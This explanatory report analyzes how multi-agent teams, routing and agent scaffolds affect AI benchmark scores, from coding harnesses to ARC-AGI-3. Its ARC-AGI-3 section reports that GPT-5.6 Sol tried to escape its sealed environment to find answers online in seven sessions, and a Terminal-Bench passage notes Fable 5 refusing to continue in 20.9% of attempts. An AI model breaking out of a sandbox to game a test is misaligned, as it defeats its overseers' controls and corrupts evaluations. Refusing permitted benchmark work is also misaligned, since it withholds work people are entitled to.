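| Qwen3-30B | 27.1 | 24.8 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 41.9 | 41.2 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.4 | 36.4 | 35.5 | 28.9 |
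| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.9 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 39.2 |

Debate lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 6.2 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.1, so it does not earn the "same sign" grade. Gemini's gain may come from extra compute, because a single Gemini agent's visible thinking stopped well short of the limit, while a team's several calls produced more of it. Telling the single agent to analyze the question first recovered 3.6 of the 5.1 points.

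Tran and Kiela also argue from theory that messages between agents can't contain more about the answer than the information the first agent already had, because they are made from that information. An ideal reader of the full text would therefore never do worse than a reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and when the researchers replaced 70% of the text with random words, the planner and its workers did clearly better than one agent. Teams may therefore be useful when the input is badly corrupted or misleading.

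### Do mixed teams help?

Models from different companies might make different mistakes, which would bring a vote closer to the independent case. But adding weaker models can lower accuracy even if their errors are independent. If a model that is right 70% of the time votes with two independent models that are each right 50% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, which is worse than the strong model alone.

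There is little direct evidence on teams that mix different models. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on 250 questions. Their errors were less correlated than those of copies of one model, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, only one of which combined models from different companies. That team, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5, scored 17%, 20 points below a team made only of the stronger model. On average, centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams made only of the stronger model, while mixed debates scored 2.0 points higher.

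Even these comparisons are inconsistent. A team in which an older Claude model directed a newer one scored 42%, which the paper reports as 10 points above a team of the newer model alone in one place and 1 point below it in another. The results do show that combining models from different companies doesn't guarantee a gain. The jury of models from three companies also overrated the same faulty Olympiad proofs. But a mixed team of similarly strong commercial models might still work, because none of these studies tested one properly.

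### Perfect selection as a ceiling

Different models succeed on different questions, so choosing the right model for each question could raise scores without any discussion among agents. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this possible gain in *The Capability Frontier* by running 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops model routers, programs that decide which model should answer a question.

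A perfect router would know each model's chance of success on every question and send the question to the model most likely to succeed. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, and perfect routing would raise this to 88.8%. Fowler and colleagues describe the gain as a 54% cut in errors, which is the average of 16 separate cuts. One of these is an 80% cut on a set of Python problems, where the score rises from 97.4% to 99.5%. Calculated from the average scores, errors fall by 36%.

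These figures already include a correction for noise. If all 21 models had a 50% chance of success on a question and tried it ten times each, the highest observed score would average 79%. Using that score for perfect routing would overstate its benefit, because choosing between identical models gains nothing. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows, so Fowler and colleagues estimated what the score would be with unlimited runs. On one coding benchmark, the correction lowered perfect routing from 53.6% to 49.1%, but the average change was small. Ten runs is few for this estimate, since their simulations suggest that the simplest formula needs about 50.

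The paper's larger figure, an 82% cut in errors, rests on the much stronger assumption that a free and perfect judge picks out a correct answer, if there is one, from 210 answers to each question, ten from every model (best-of-210). The paper presents the result as a gain at matched cost, but its table gives an average cost of $9.34 per question, against $0.17 for the best single model. On multiple-choice questions, 210 answers will often include the right letter by luck, and the judge would have to know the answer to choose it.

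Perfect selection, which uses the answer key, sets the ceiling for any method that chooses among the same models' answers. A real selector has only the question and perhaps the candidate answers, so it may fall well short. It can even do worse than always using the best model if it often switches away from that model's correct answers. Debate and refinement are not bound by this ceiling because they can produce answers that were not among the candidates.

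Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, found a similar gap between prompts. On 500 mathematics problems, a perfect choice among six prompts would have beaten the best fixed prompt by 10 to 26 points on three small open-weight models. They also calibrated and tested a real router on the same separate set of 120 problems, where it beat the best fixed method on only one of five models.

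## How much do gains differ when several models get the same scaffold?

The same scaffold can raise one model's score by more than ten points and leave another's almost unchanged. But pass rates mostly differ by a few points between well-developed coding scaffolds, about as much as between two runs of the same system. Large gains and losses tend to appear when one scaffold hinders a particular model and another doesn't.

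### What a controlled comparison needs

A controlled comparison runs every scaffold on every model, so that readers don't mistake differences between scaffolds for differences between models. The tasks and tools should also stay the same, because a scaffold that plans ahead might score higher only because it has a better search tool.

Repeated runs matter because a model's results vary from run to run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models with three coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard software tasks, the median repeat changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Without the repeats, the 13% change after switching scaffolds would have looked like an effect of the scaffold.

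The last requirement is a test of the interaction between scaffold and model. The test compares a regression in which a given scaffold multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every model with one in which the factor can differ between models. With three scaffolds and five models, the second regression has (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 extra parameters, so it will fit somewhat better even if the gains are equal. In that case, the usual measure of improvement, a chi-squared statistic, would average 8. A value far above 8 is evidence that the gains differ.

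### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace came close to this design. The tasks were from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each in every scaffold, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs. The scaffolds were:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools.
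- A three-role team, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater reviews progress and can call for revisions.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without access to tools, and a fresh call then follows it.

One model played every role in a given run. During the experiment, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended the attempt. This happened mostly to Claude Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds at Level 2, so Starace analyzed the results both with those failed attempts counted as wrong and with them left out. The table gives the Level 2 results in percentage points:

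| Model | Best minus worst scaffold, failures counted as wrong | Best minus worst scaffold, failures left out | Three-role team minus ReAct, failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 | +27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 | +22.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 | +19.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 | +1.6 |

The chi-squared statistic for the interaction was between 81 and 122, depending on which attempts the analysis included, so the differences among models are very unlikely to be due to chance. The three-role team clearly beat ReAct on the three Claude models, but its small leads on Gemini and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

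Gemini did benefit from a different scaffold, however. Planner-then-executor raised its Level 2 score from about 69% to 86%, the best result at that level for any model and scaffold. The same scaffold gave GPT-5.5 the best Level 1 score in the study, 84.9%, but reduced Haiku's to 22.6%, about 23 points below Haiku's score with its best scaffold. Planner-then-executor therefore does not meet even the "same sign" grade of transfer.

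The individual numbers are less certain than the interaction. Opus's gap is 28 points if the attempts lost to the software error would have succeeded as often as the others, and 14 points if they would all have failed. About a fifth of Opus's attempts in the planning scaffolds at Level 2 did not finish, and the true gap is probably between the two.

GPT-5.5's 6-point gap between its best and worst scaffolds may be noise. Starace describes the gap as narrowly above zero, but the best score minus the worst can never be negative, so noise alone would make it positive. The 95% interval for the difference between two scaffolds on Haiku was about ±9 points. With that much noise, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would typically differ by 5 or 6 points.

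The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct operated a browser page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The Claude models may have gained from the search tool rather than from teamwork. Opus's results fit this explanation quite well, because the two scaffolds that share tools gave similar gains despite organizing the work differently. Compared with ReAct, the three-role team multiplied Opus's odds of success by about 3.3, and planner-then-executor by about 3.6. Opus may instead benefit from any explicit plan. Comparing only the two scaffolds with equal tools still shows an interaction, since planner-then-executor beat the team by 11 points on Gemini at Level 2 but did clearly worse than the team on Haiku at Level 1.

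Finally, Starace had planned to let the models reason at length before each response but turned this off to save money. That could favor scaffolds with a separate planning step, because the plan would replace some of the missing reasoning. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with only a command line, but rose by 2 to 3 points in two more elaborate scaffolds. The gaps on GAIA might be much smaller with reasoning on, which is how most people would use these models for such tasks.

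### The choice of reference scaffold

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the same kind of interaction in existing results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of models on several benchmarks, usually in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, switching from the general scaffold to one called Self-Debug consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching to a scaffold called Open Deep Research helped some models and hurt others. Most of the specialist scaffolds raised average accuracy, though some did so by using many more tokens.

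All of these gains are relative to HAL's general scaffold, in which a model takes every action, even a web search, by writing and running Python code. A model that does this badly will improve in almost any other scaffold.

The effect of the reference follows from the formula score = model effect + scaffold effect + interaction. Subtracting a model's score in reference scaffold R from its score in scaffold S gives:

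gain = (scaffold effect of S − scaffold effect of R) + (interaction with S − interaction with R)

The model's own effect cancels, but its interaction with the reference does not. Here is an invented example, in per cent:

| Model | Score in reference R | Score in reference Q | Score in S | Gain over R | Gain over Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 65 | +25 | +5 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 65 | +5 | +5 |

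With R as the reference, S appears to help model A five times as much as model B, but with Q as the reference, the gains are equal. S works equally well on both models, and the gains differ under R only because A does poorly with R. The mix of gains and losses on GAIA may therefore reflect HAL's general scaffold as much as Open Deep Research. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about the size of gains. Many of the same scaffolds would have looked extremely good if the reference had allowed no tools.

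The data are also not a controlled comparison, because some models ran in only one scaffold on a given benchmark. The leaderboard can therefore show that models and scaffolds interact, but it is less suited to measuring how large those interactions usually are.

### Small average differences in coding

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding scaffolds for their own models, and many engineers assume that a model does best in its maker's scaffold. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested this on 80 private coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's scaffold, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's, and both ran in deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted every task twice.

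Opus solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one, a difference of −1.25 points. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one, a difference of +1.25 points. The 95% intervals for these differences run from −10.0 to +7.5 for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so either kind of scaffold could still have an advantage of several points.

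Opus's average also hides two large differences in opposite directions. On 61 tasks from real code repositories, Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse than the neutral one. On 19 programming-contest problems, it did 23.7 points better. Weighted by the number of tasks, these almost cancel:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

If the task type made no difference, shuffling the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks would produce a contrast this large only about three times in 1,000. But Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both scaffolds, so its results aren't evidence for or against the pattern.

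The choice of tasks also limits what the averages mean. Arjmandi first ran the two companies' own systems on 256 tasks, then kept all 24 on which they disagreed and 56 of the rest. Those 24 tasks make up 30% of the final set but only 9% of the original one.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two Chinese models in the same three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. That 8-point difference is the largest in the study, but it amounts to four tasks, and its 95% interval includes zero.

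How the scaffolds failed was more consistent across the two models. Only OpenHands had failures that Vats and Golev attributed to accepting a plausible but wrong solution, with six on Qwen and eight on MiniMax, while Goose had none on either model.

Vats and Golev's headline result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This ratio is probably too high and needs better measurement. Goose's figure for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns, while OpenCode's figure is about 26,000 per turn. Goose's 750 seems low because scaffolds normally resend the conversation with every call, and the instructions alone could take up that much. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently, and Goose's count may well omit most of the resent text. The differences in token use are real, though. *Pairing Matters*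 (2026), which measured token use outside the scaffolds, found 9- to 18-fold differences between scaffolds running the same small model.

Liu and Han's study, which compared Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, provides the tightest limits on differences in pass rate. Averaged over seven models on the 45 hard tasks, the scaffolds differed by at most 1.5 points. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sends the most text with each call and mini-SWE-agent the least, so Claude Code's elaborate instructions and extra tools did little for the average pass rate.

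There were exceptions in both directions. On Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points over the 445 tasks. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but the two scaffolds did about equally well on the larger set. A developer who tested OpenCode on only one of these models or task sets could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

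### How both sets of results can be true

A scaffold can have a large effect on one model but a small average effect across models, because gains and losses cancel. The large effect can also disappear when researchers change the conditions that caused it. OpenCode's loss on Qwen3.8-27B is an example. Qwen sometimes wrote a response longer than the scaffold allowed. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The improvement fits this explanation but could still be due to chance (p = 0.076). A model that writes shorter responses would not have this problem.

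*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows the same dependence on limits. It compares two versions of a scaffold. One kept the entire conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the model ran out of room and intervened when the work stalled. When the model could read only 20,480 tokens at a time, the second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger reading limit, the two versions had similar results on the same benchmark. Testing at only one of these limits would therefore give a misleading picture of how much memory management helps.

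Some large differences come only from faults in the connection between a scaffold and a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. METR calls this kind of failure spurious in its guidelines.

The coding scaffolds may also have similar average scores because a capable model can do most of its work through any of them. Liu and Han separately tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without its command line, and in a version from a year earlier. In each test, the number of hard-set tasks Claude Opus 5 solved differed from its usual number by at most one. By contrast, web browsing results depend heavily on which tools the scaffold provides, and results on interactive tests such as the ARC-AGI-3 games depend heavily on how the scaffold presents them.

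Everyday office work may be more like browsing than coding in this respect. On the 77 tasks of *EverydayBench* (2026), which include planning, looking things up and producing documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 in Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code. The comparison used only one model, so it can't show whether Codex would help other models as much. OpenAI may have trained Luna to work in Codex, its own scaffold, which would make the gain less likely to carry over.

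Two other reports give evidence that models do better in their own makers' scaffolds. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* found that models searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their makers' scaffolds as in a generic one, and scored noticeably higher. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line. However, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported, though Anthropic's test may have differed in ways besides the scaffold. Given these mixed results and Arjmandi's null result, it is hard to predict how much a scaffold will help a model just from knowing that the same company built both.

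### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

Models that score far apart tend to keep their ranking across scaffolds, but the order of close competitors often changes. In Liu and Han's hard set, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of seven models and Qwen3.6-35B last in every scaffold. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came second in OpenCode, where it solved 27 of the 45 tasks, but fourth in mini-SWE-agent, where it averaged 20.5. Someone choosing among the cheaper models might therefore have picked a different one depending on the scaffold.

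Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold largely preserved the order of models on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, but substantially reordered them on most of the other benchmarks in their data. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, which found that rankings stayed stable even when scores became hard to predict. Both findings could hold, because the models in one study may be more closely matched than those in the other.

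Companies' announcements often compare close competitors, and a change of scaffold can reverse their order. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, as 88.0%. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 scored only about 81 to 83% in that same scaffold, which put it 1 to 3 points behind Fable 5 instead of nearly 4 ahead. The comparison is still not entirely fair, because Fable 5 refused to continue on safety grounds in 20.9% of its attempts and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over.

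How researchers treat failures can also affect whether the ranking changes. In Starace's Level 2 results, Gemini beat Opus with ReAct, 69% to 56%. With the three-role team, Opus led by about 9 points if the attempts lost to the software error are excluded, but trailed by about 5 if they count as wrong.

### Do stronger models gain less from a scaffold?

There is evidence that a stronger model gains less than a weaker one from the same scaffold on some tasks and more on others. It might gain less because it already plans, checks its work and recovers from mistakes without being told, and more because it can follow complicated instructions that confuse a weaker model.

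METR's 2024 results gave an early hint that training can provide some of the same gains as a scaffold. In the same basic scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4 base model, which had only learned to continue text, completed 5±2% of METR's tasks, while the June 2023 version, further trained to follow instructions, completed 30±6%. This gain of 26 points (before rounding) was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's work on the scaffold then added only 8 points, which could be due to chance.

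METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. The comparison was somewhat biased toward that conclusion because METR spent only a day or two trying to improve the untrained model's performance. METR also could not try every technique or train the model with full access to its weights, so other methods might have added more than 8 points. METR also ran its scaffolds on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it had developed them mainly on GPT-4, so this comparison can't cleanly show whether a scaffold helps strong models less than weak ones.

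Starace tested whether the scaffold matters less for more capable models, having predicted beforehand that it would. At Level 1, with failed attempts excluded, the results within the Claude family matched the prediction. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the most capable of the three, was the most sensitive to its scaffold. Difficulty may explain the change, since Opus with ReAct already got 83% of the Level 1 questions right and had little left to gain, but got only 56% right at Level 2. The unequal tools and the absence of extended reasoning could also have contributed.

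The Center for AI Safety's results suggest the opposite. Codex's advantage over Terminus-2 was 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), which compared how agents worked rather than how much their scores improved, also found that changing the scaffold altered Claude Opus 4.6's working process much less than another model's.

A more recent comparison covers models from several companies. Ramp, a business-software company, published a chart of how models performed on coding tasks in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic scaffold with only a command line. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the losses in the generic scaffold with each model's score on the Intelligence Index, a general measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These are the three largest and three smallest losses among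 the 13 models:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Maker's scaffold (%) | Generic scaffold (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

Models with higher index scores tended to lose less (p = 0.051), and the index accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from zero to very strong (about 0 to 0.85). GPT-6.1 Terra and Meta's Muse Wonder have nearly the same index score, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

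Which company made a model may matter as much as how strong the model is. Both Claude models did about as well in the generic scaffold as in Anthropic's own, while the two GPT models in the table each scored almost ten points lower in the generic scaffold than in Codex. OpenAI may train its models to rely more on features of Codex, or Codex may be a better scaffold. Ramp's comparison can't separate these explanations because both the model and the company's scaffold change between companies. Running Claude models in Codex and GPT models in Claude Code would help separate them.

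How much the gains differ also depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or odds. The table below compares each model's best and worst scaffolds on both scales, using Liu and Han's pass rates on their larger set of tasks. DeepSeek's figures are averages of two runs.

| Model | Best scaffold (%) | Worst scaffold (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.5 | 66.6 | 4.9 | 1.26 |
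| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 9.2 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.6 | 81.8 | 1.8 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 2.0 | 1.44 |

The two stronger models seem much less sensitive to the scaffold than the two weaker ones when the gaps are measured in points, but Opus 5.5 has the second-largest gap when they are measured in odds. Claude Code's 2-point lead on Opus 5.5 was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for multiple comparisons. Every gap in the table also includes some noise because it is the highest of three scores minus the lowest. Four models are too few to establish a trend on either scale.

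## Why do ARC-AGI-3 scores depend so heavily on the scaffold?

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the scaffold because a model has to learn each game by playing it, and some scaffolds discard much of what it has learned. The scoring formula then magnifies the effect. In Liu and Han's study, the same model's scores mostly differed by a few points between coding scaffolds, but on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another at the same reasoning effort.

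### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new things, described the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, then sees how the grid changes. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

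Ten members of the public tried each game. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model that completes the level scores:

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25% rather than 50%. One that takes fewer actions than the baseline gets a limited bonus. Later levels count for more, with level 6 worth six times as much as level 1. A model can't skip a level, and every level it fails to reach scores zero.

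Together these rules can turn a moderate improvement in play into a very large increase in score. Suppose a model finishes the first three levels of a six-level game, taking twice as many actions as the baseline, and then gets stuck. The weights add up to 21 and the finished levels account for 6, so it scores 0.25 × 6/21, or about 7%. If better memory lets it finish all six levels with 25% more actions than the baseline, it scores 64%.

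Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time, or run code if the scaffold allows it, without lowering its score. A scaffold that lets the model try 1,000 moves in a simulation and then play the best ten therefore has an advantage.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. Scores on different sets aren't directly comparable, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of how hard the public games are. Its 2026 paper describes them as materially easier than the private ones, while its later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Public scores are also easier to inflate. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

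### July: keeping the model's reasoning

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize gave every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools, but carried each reply forward to the next turn so that a model could leave notes for itself. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2%.

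OpenAI had expected a higher score from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished much longer video games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the shortfall to two features of the official scaffold.

The first was that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's models write out this reasoning before they reply, separately from the reply. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn.

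The second feature was rolling truncation, in which the scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In a long game, this removed the model's early experiments, which may have been where it discovered the rules.

OpenAI ran the games through its own API with two settings turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary, so the model can continue from what it has learned. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

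A scaffold can raise a score by removing an obstacle, adding a tool or supplying a strategy. These two settings mainly removed an obstacle. They gave the model access to what it had already thought and seen, but no code to run and no advice about games. Compaction does a little more, since someone or something has to decide what goes into the summary, but the summary comes from the model's own history.

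The gain of 25 points probably overstates how much better the model played. Because of the squared formula, finishing the same levels with 41% fewer actions would raise a model's score by the same factor of 2.9. GPT-5.6 Sol also got further, however. It completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

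Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% can't show which model was better, though some coverage treated the result as a victory over Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two scores, but Sol's came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. In the official scaffold, Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public set than on the semi-private one. No one had tested Opus 5 with equivalent settings either, and ARC Prize had tested it only at High reasoning effort because time was short.

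### August: a computer and a log file

Two weeks later, the developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 access to a computer through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title compares scaffolds to a rope that ties models down, the model had a command for making moves and a file that recorded everything so far. It had no internet connection, and the prompt did not suggest any method.

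Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games and finished 24 of the 25 on its first try. With two tries at each game, it scored 99.3%. It wrote 269 programs during the single pass, totaling nearly 12,700 lines. These included a parser for every game, which turns the grid into a list of objects, as well as search programs for 23 games and working simulators for nine. The whole run cost $540.

Berman's scaffold let Opus 5 write and run code, and it removed the memory obstacle by keeping a log that never dropped old moves. It supplied almost no strategy. Nobody told Opus 5 to build a simulator, and it didn't build one for 16 of the games.

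Berman then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the same additions in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. It scored 73.7% and used about three times as many actions as Opus 5. This comparison is the closest the summer's results come to testing one scaffold on two models, but Claude Code and Codex differ in many ways. The 22.5-point difference could come from the models, the scaffolds or how well each model fits its scaffold.

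The Codex result is more useful when set beside Sol's other scores on the same 25 games:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official scaffold | 13.3 | |
| Reasoning retained, history compacted | 38.3 | +25.0 |
| Codex, with code and a log file | 73.7 | +35.4 |

Codex already retains reasoning and compacts long conversations, so most of the last increase probably comes from the computer. On these figures, adding that tool helped Sol at least as much as retaining reasoning and compacting conversations did. The comparison is rough, because different people ran the tests and Berman used a slightly lower reasoning effort than OpenAI.

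Tools also create a risk that a model will find answers online. In seven of the 25 sessions, Sol tried to get out of its sealed environment to look for them, while Opus 5 never did. If the environment had not been sealed, some of Sol's score could have come from solutions people had posted. ARC Prize keeps tools off by default in its own tests and rules out web search in particular because searches could leak the semi-private games.

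### August: NVIDIA's 100%, and what to compare it with

On August 21, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) system had scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. In the post's subheading, NVIDIA describes this as raising the model "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up low-level programs for its chips, a task on which the system worked by itself for seven days and tried more than 500 approaches. AVO can write and run code, and its persistent memory carries earlier results and reasoning forward. A supervisor checks for stalled progress and can redirect the main agent.

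The 70-point difference between those two scores doesn't measure AVO's contribution. The 30% is ARC Prize's July score for Opus 5 on the semi-private games, at High effort and without tools. The 100% is for the public games, at a different effort level, in a system with tools and memory. NVIDIA also warns in its post against reading the difference as AVO's contribution. To measure that contribution, someone would have to run Opus 5 on the public games in the official scaffold, at the effort level AVO used, and then add AVO's parts one at a time.

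Berman's result is a much better baseline because it used the same model on the same games. AVO scored 3.8 points higher. Each game is worth 4 points, so the one game Opus 5 did not finish in Berman's scaffold could explain nearly all of the difference. Another system, VISTA, also completed all 183 levels with Opus 5. AVO took 6,624 actions, about 12% fewer than VISTA's 7,542. NVIDIA suggests that AVO's memory may have reduced repeated exploration but notes that the experiment did not isolate its effect. The memory and the supervisor may have made play more efficient, but Opus 5 had already solved nearly everything with a simple scaffold.

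AVO mostly added tools and memory. Its supervisor can also tell the agent to try something else, which is closer to a strategy but would apply to any long task. Other systems prescribe much more. NVIDIA describes one, Tycho, as building an explicit, executable model of each game. *Schema* (2026) similarly uses program induction, in which the agent looks for a program that reproduces its observations.

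A strong model may not need such a strategy much. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, cites research on PRO-LONG, a scaffold that keeps the history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. In that research, PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema and another specialized system while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. This fits Berman's experience, but Strands Agents built its own product on PRO-LONG, so it has an interest in a favorable comparison.

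### September: one model in two official scaffolds

ARC Prize ran the cleanest comparison itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026), it reported results for one model on the semi-private games in two scaffolds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features to keep the model's reasoning between moves and to compact long conversations. These are the settings that OpenAI had recommended in July. The table gives scores and costs at four levels of reasoning effort:

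| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different rows. At the same effort, the gap is anywhere from 36 to 60 points.

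In the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to max added 24 points, likely because a model that thinks harder on each move can reconstruct more of what it has forgotten and write better notes for the next turn. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. The model may no longer have needed to reconstruct anything, but scores this close to 100% also leave little room for differences to appear. The order of the four adapter scores means very little, because ARC Prize scores a single run per condition and one semi-private game is worth 1.8 points.

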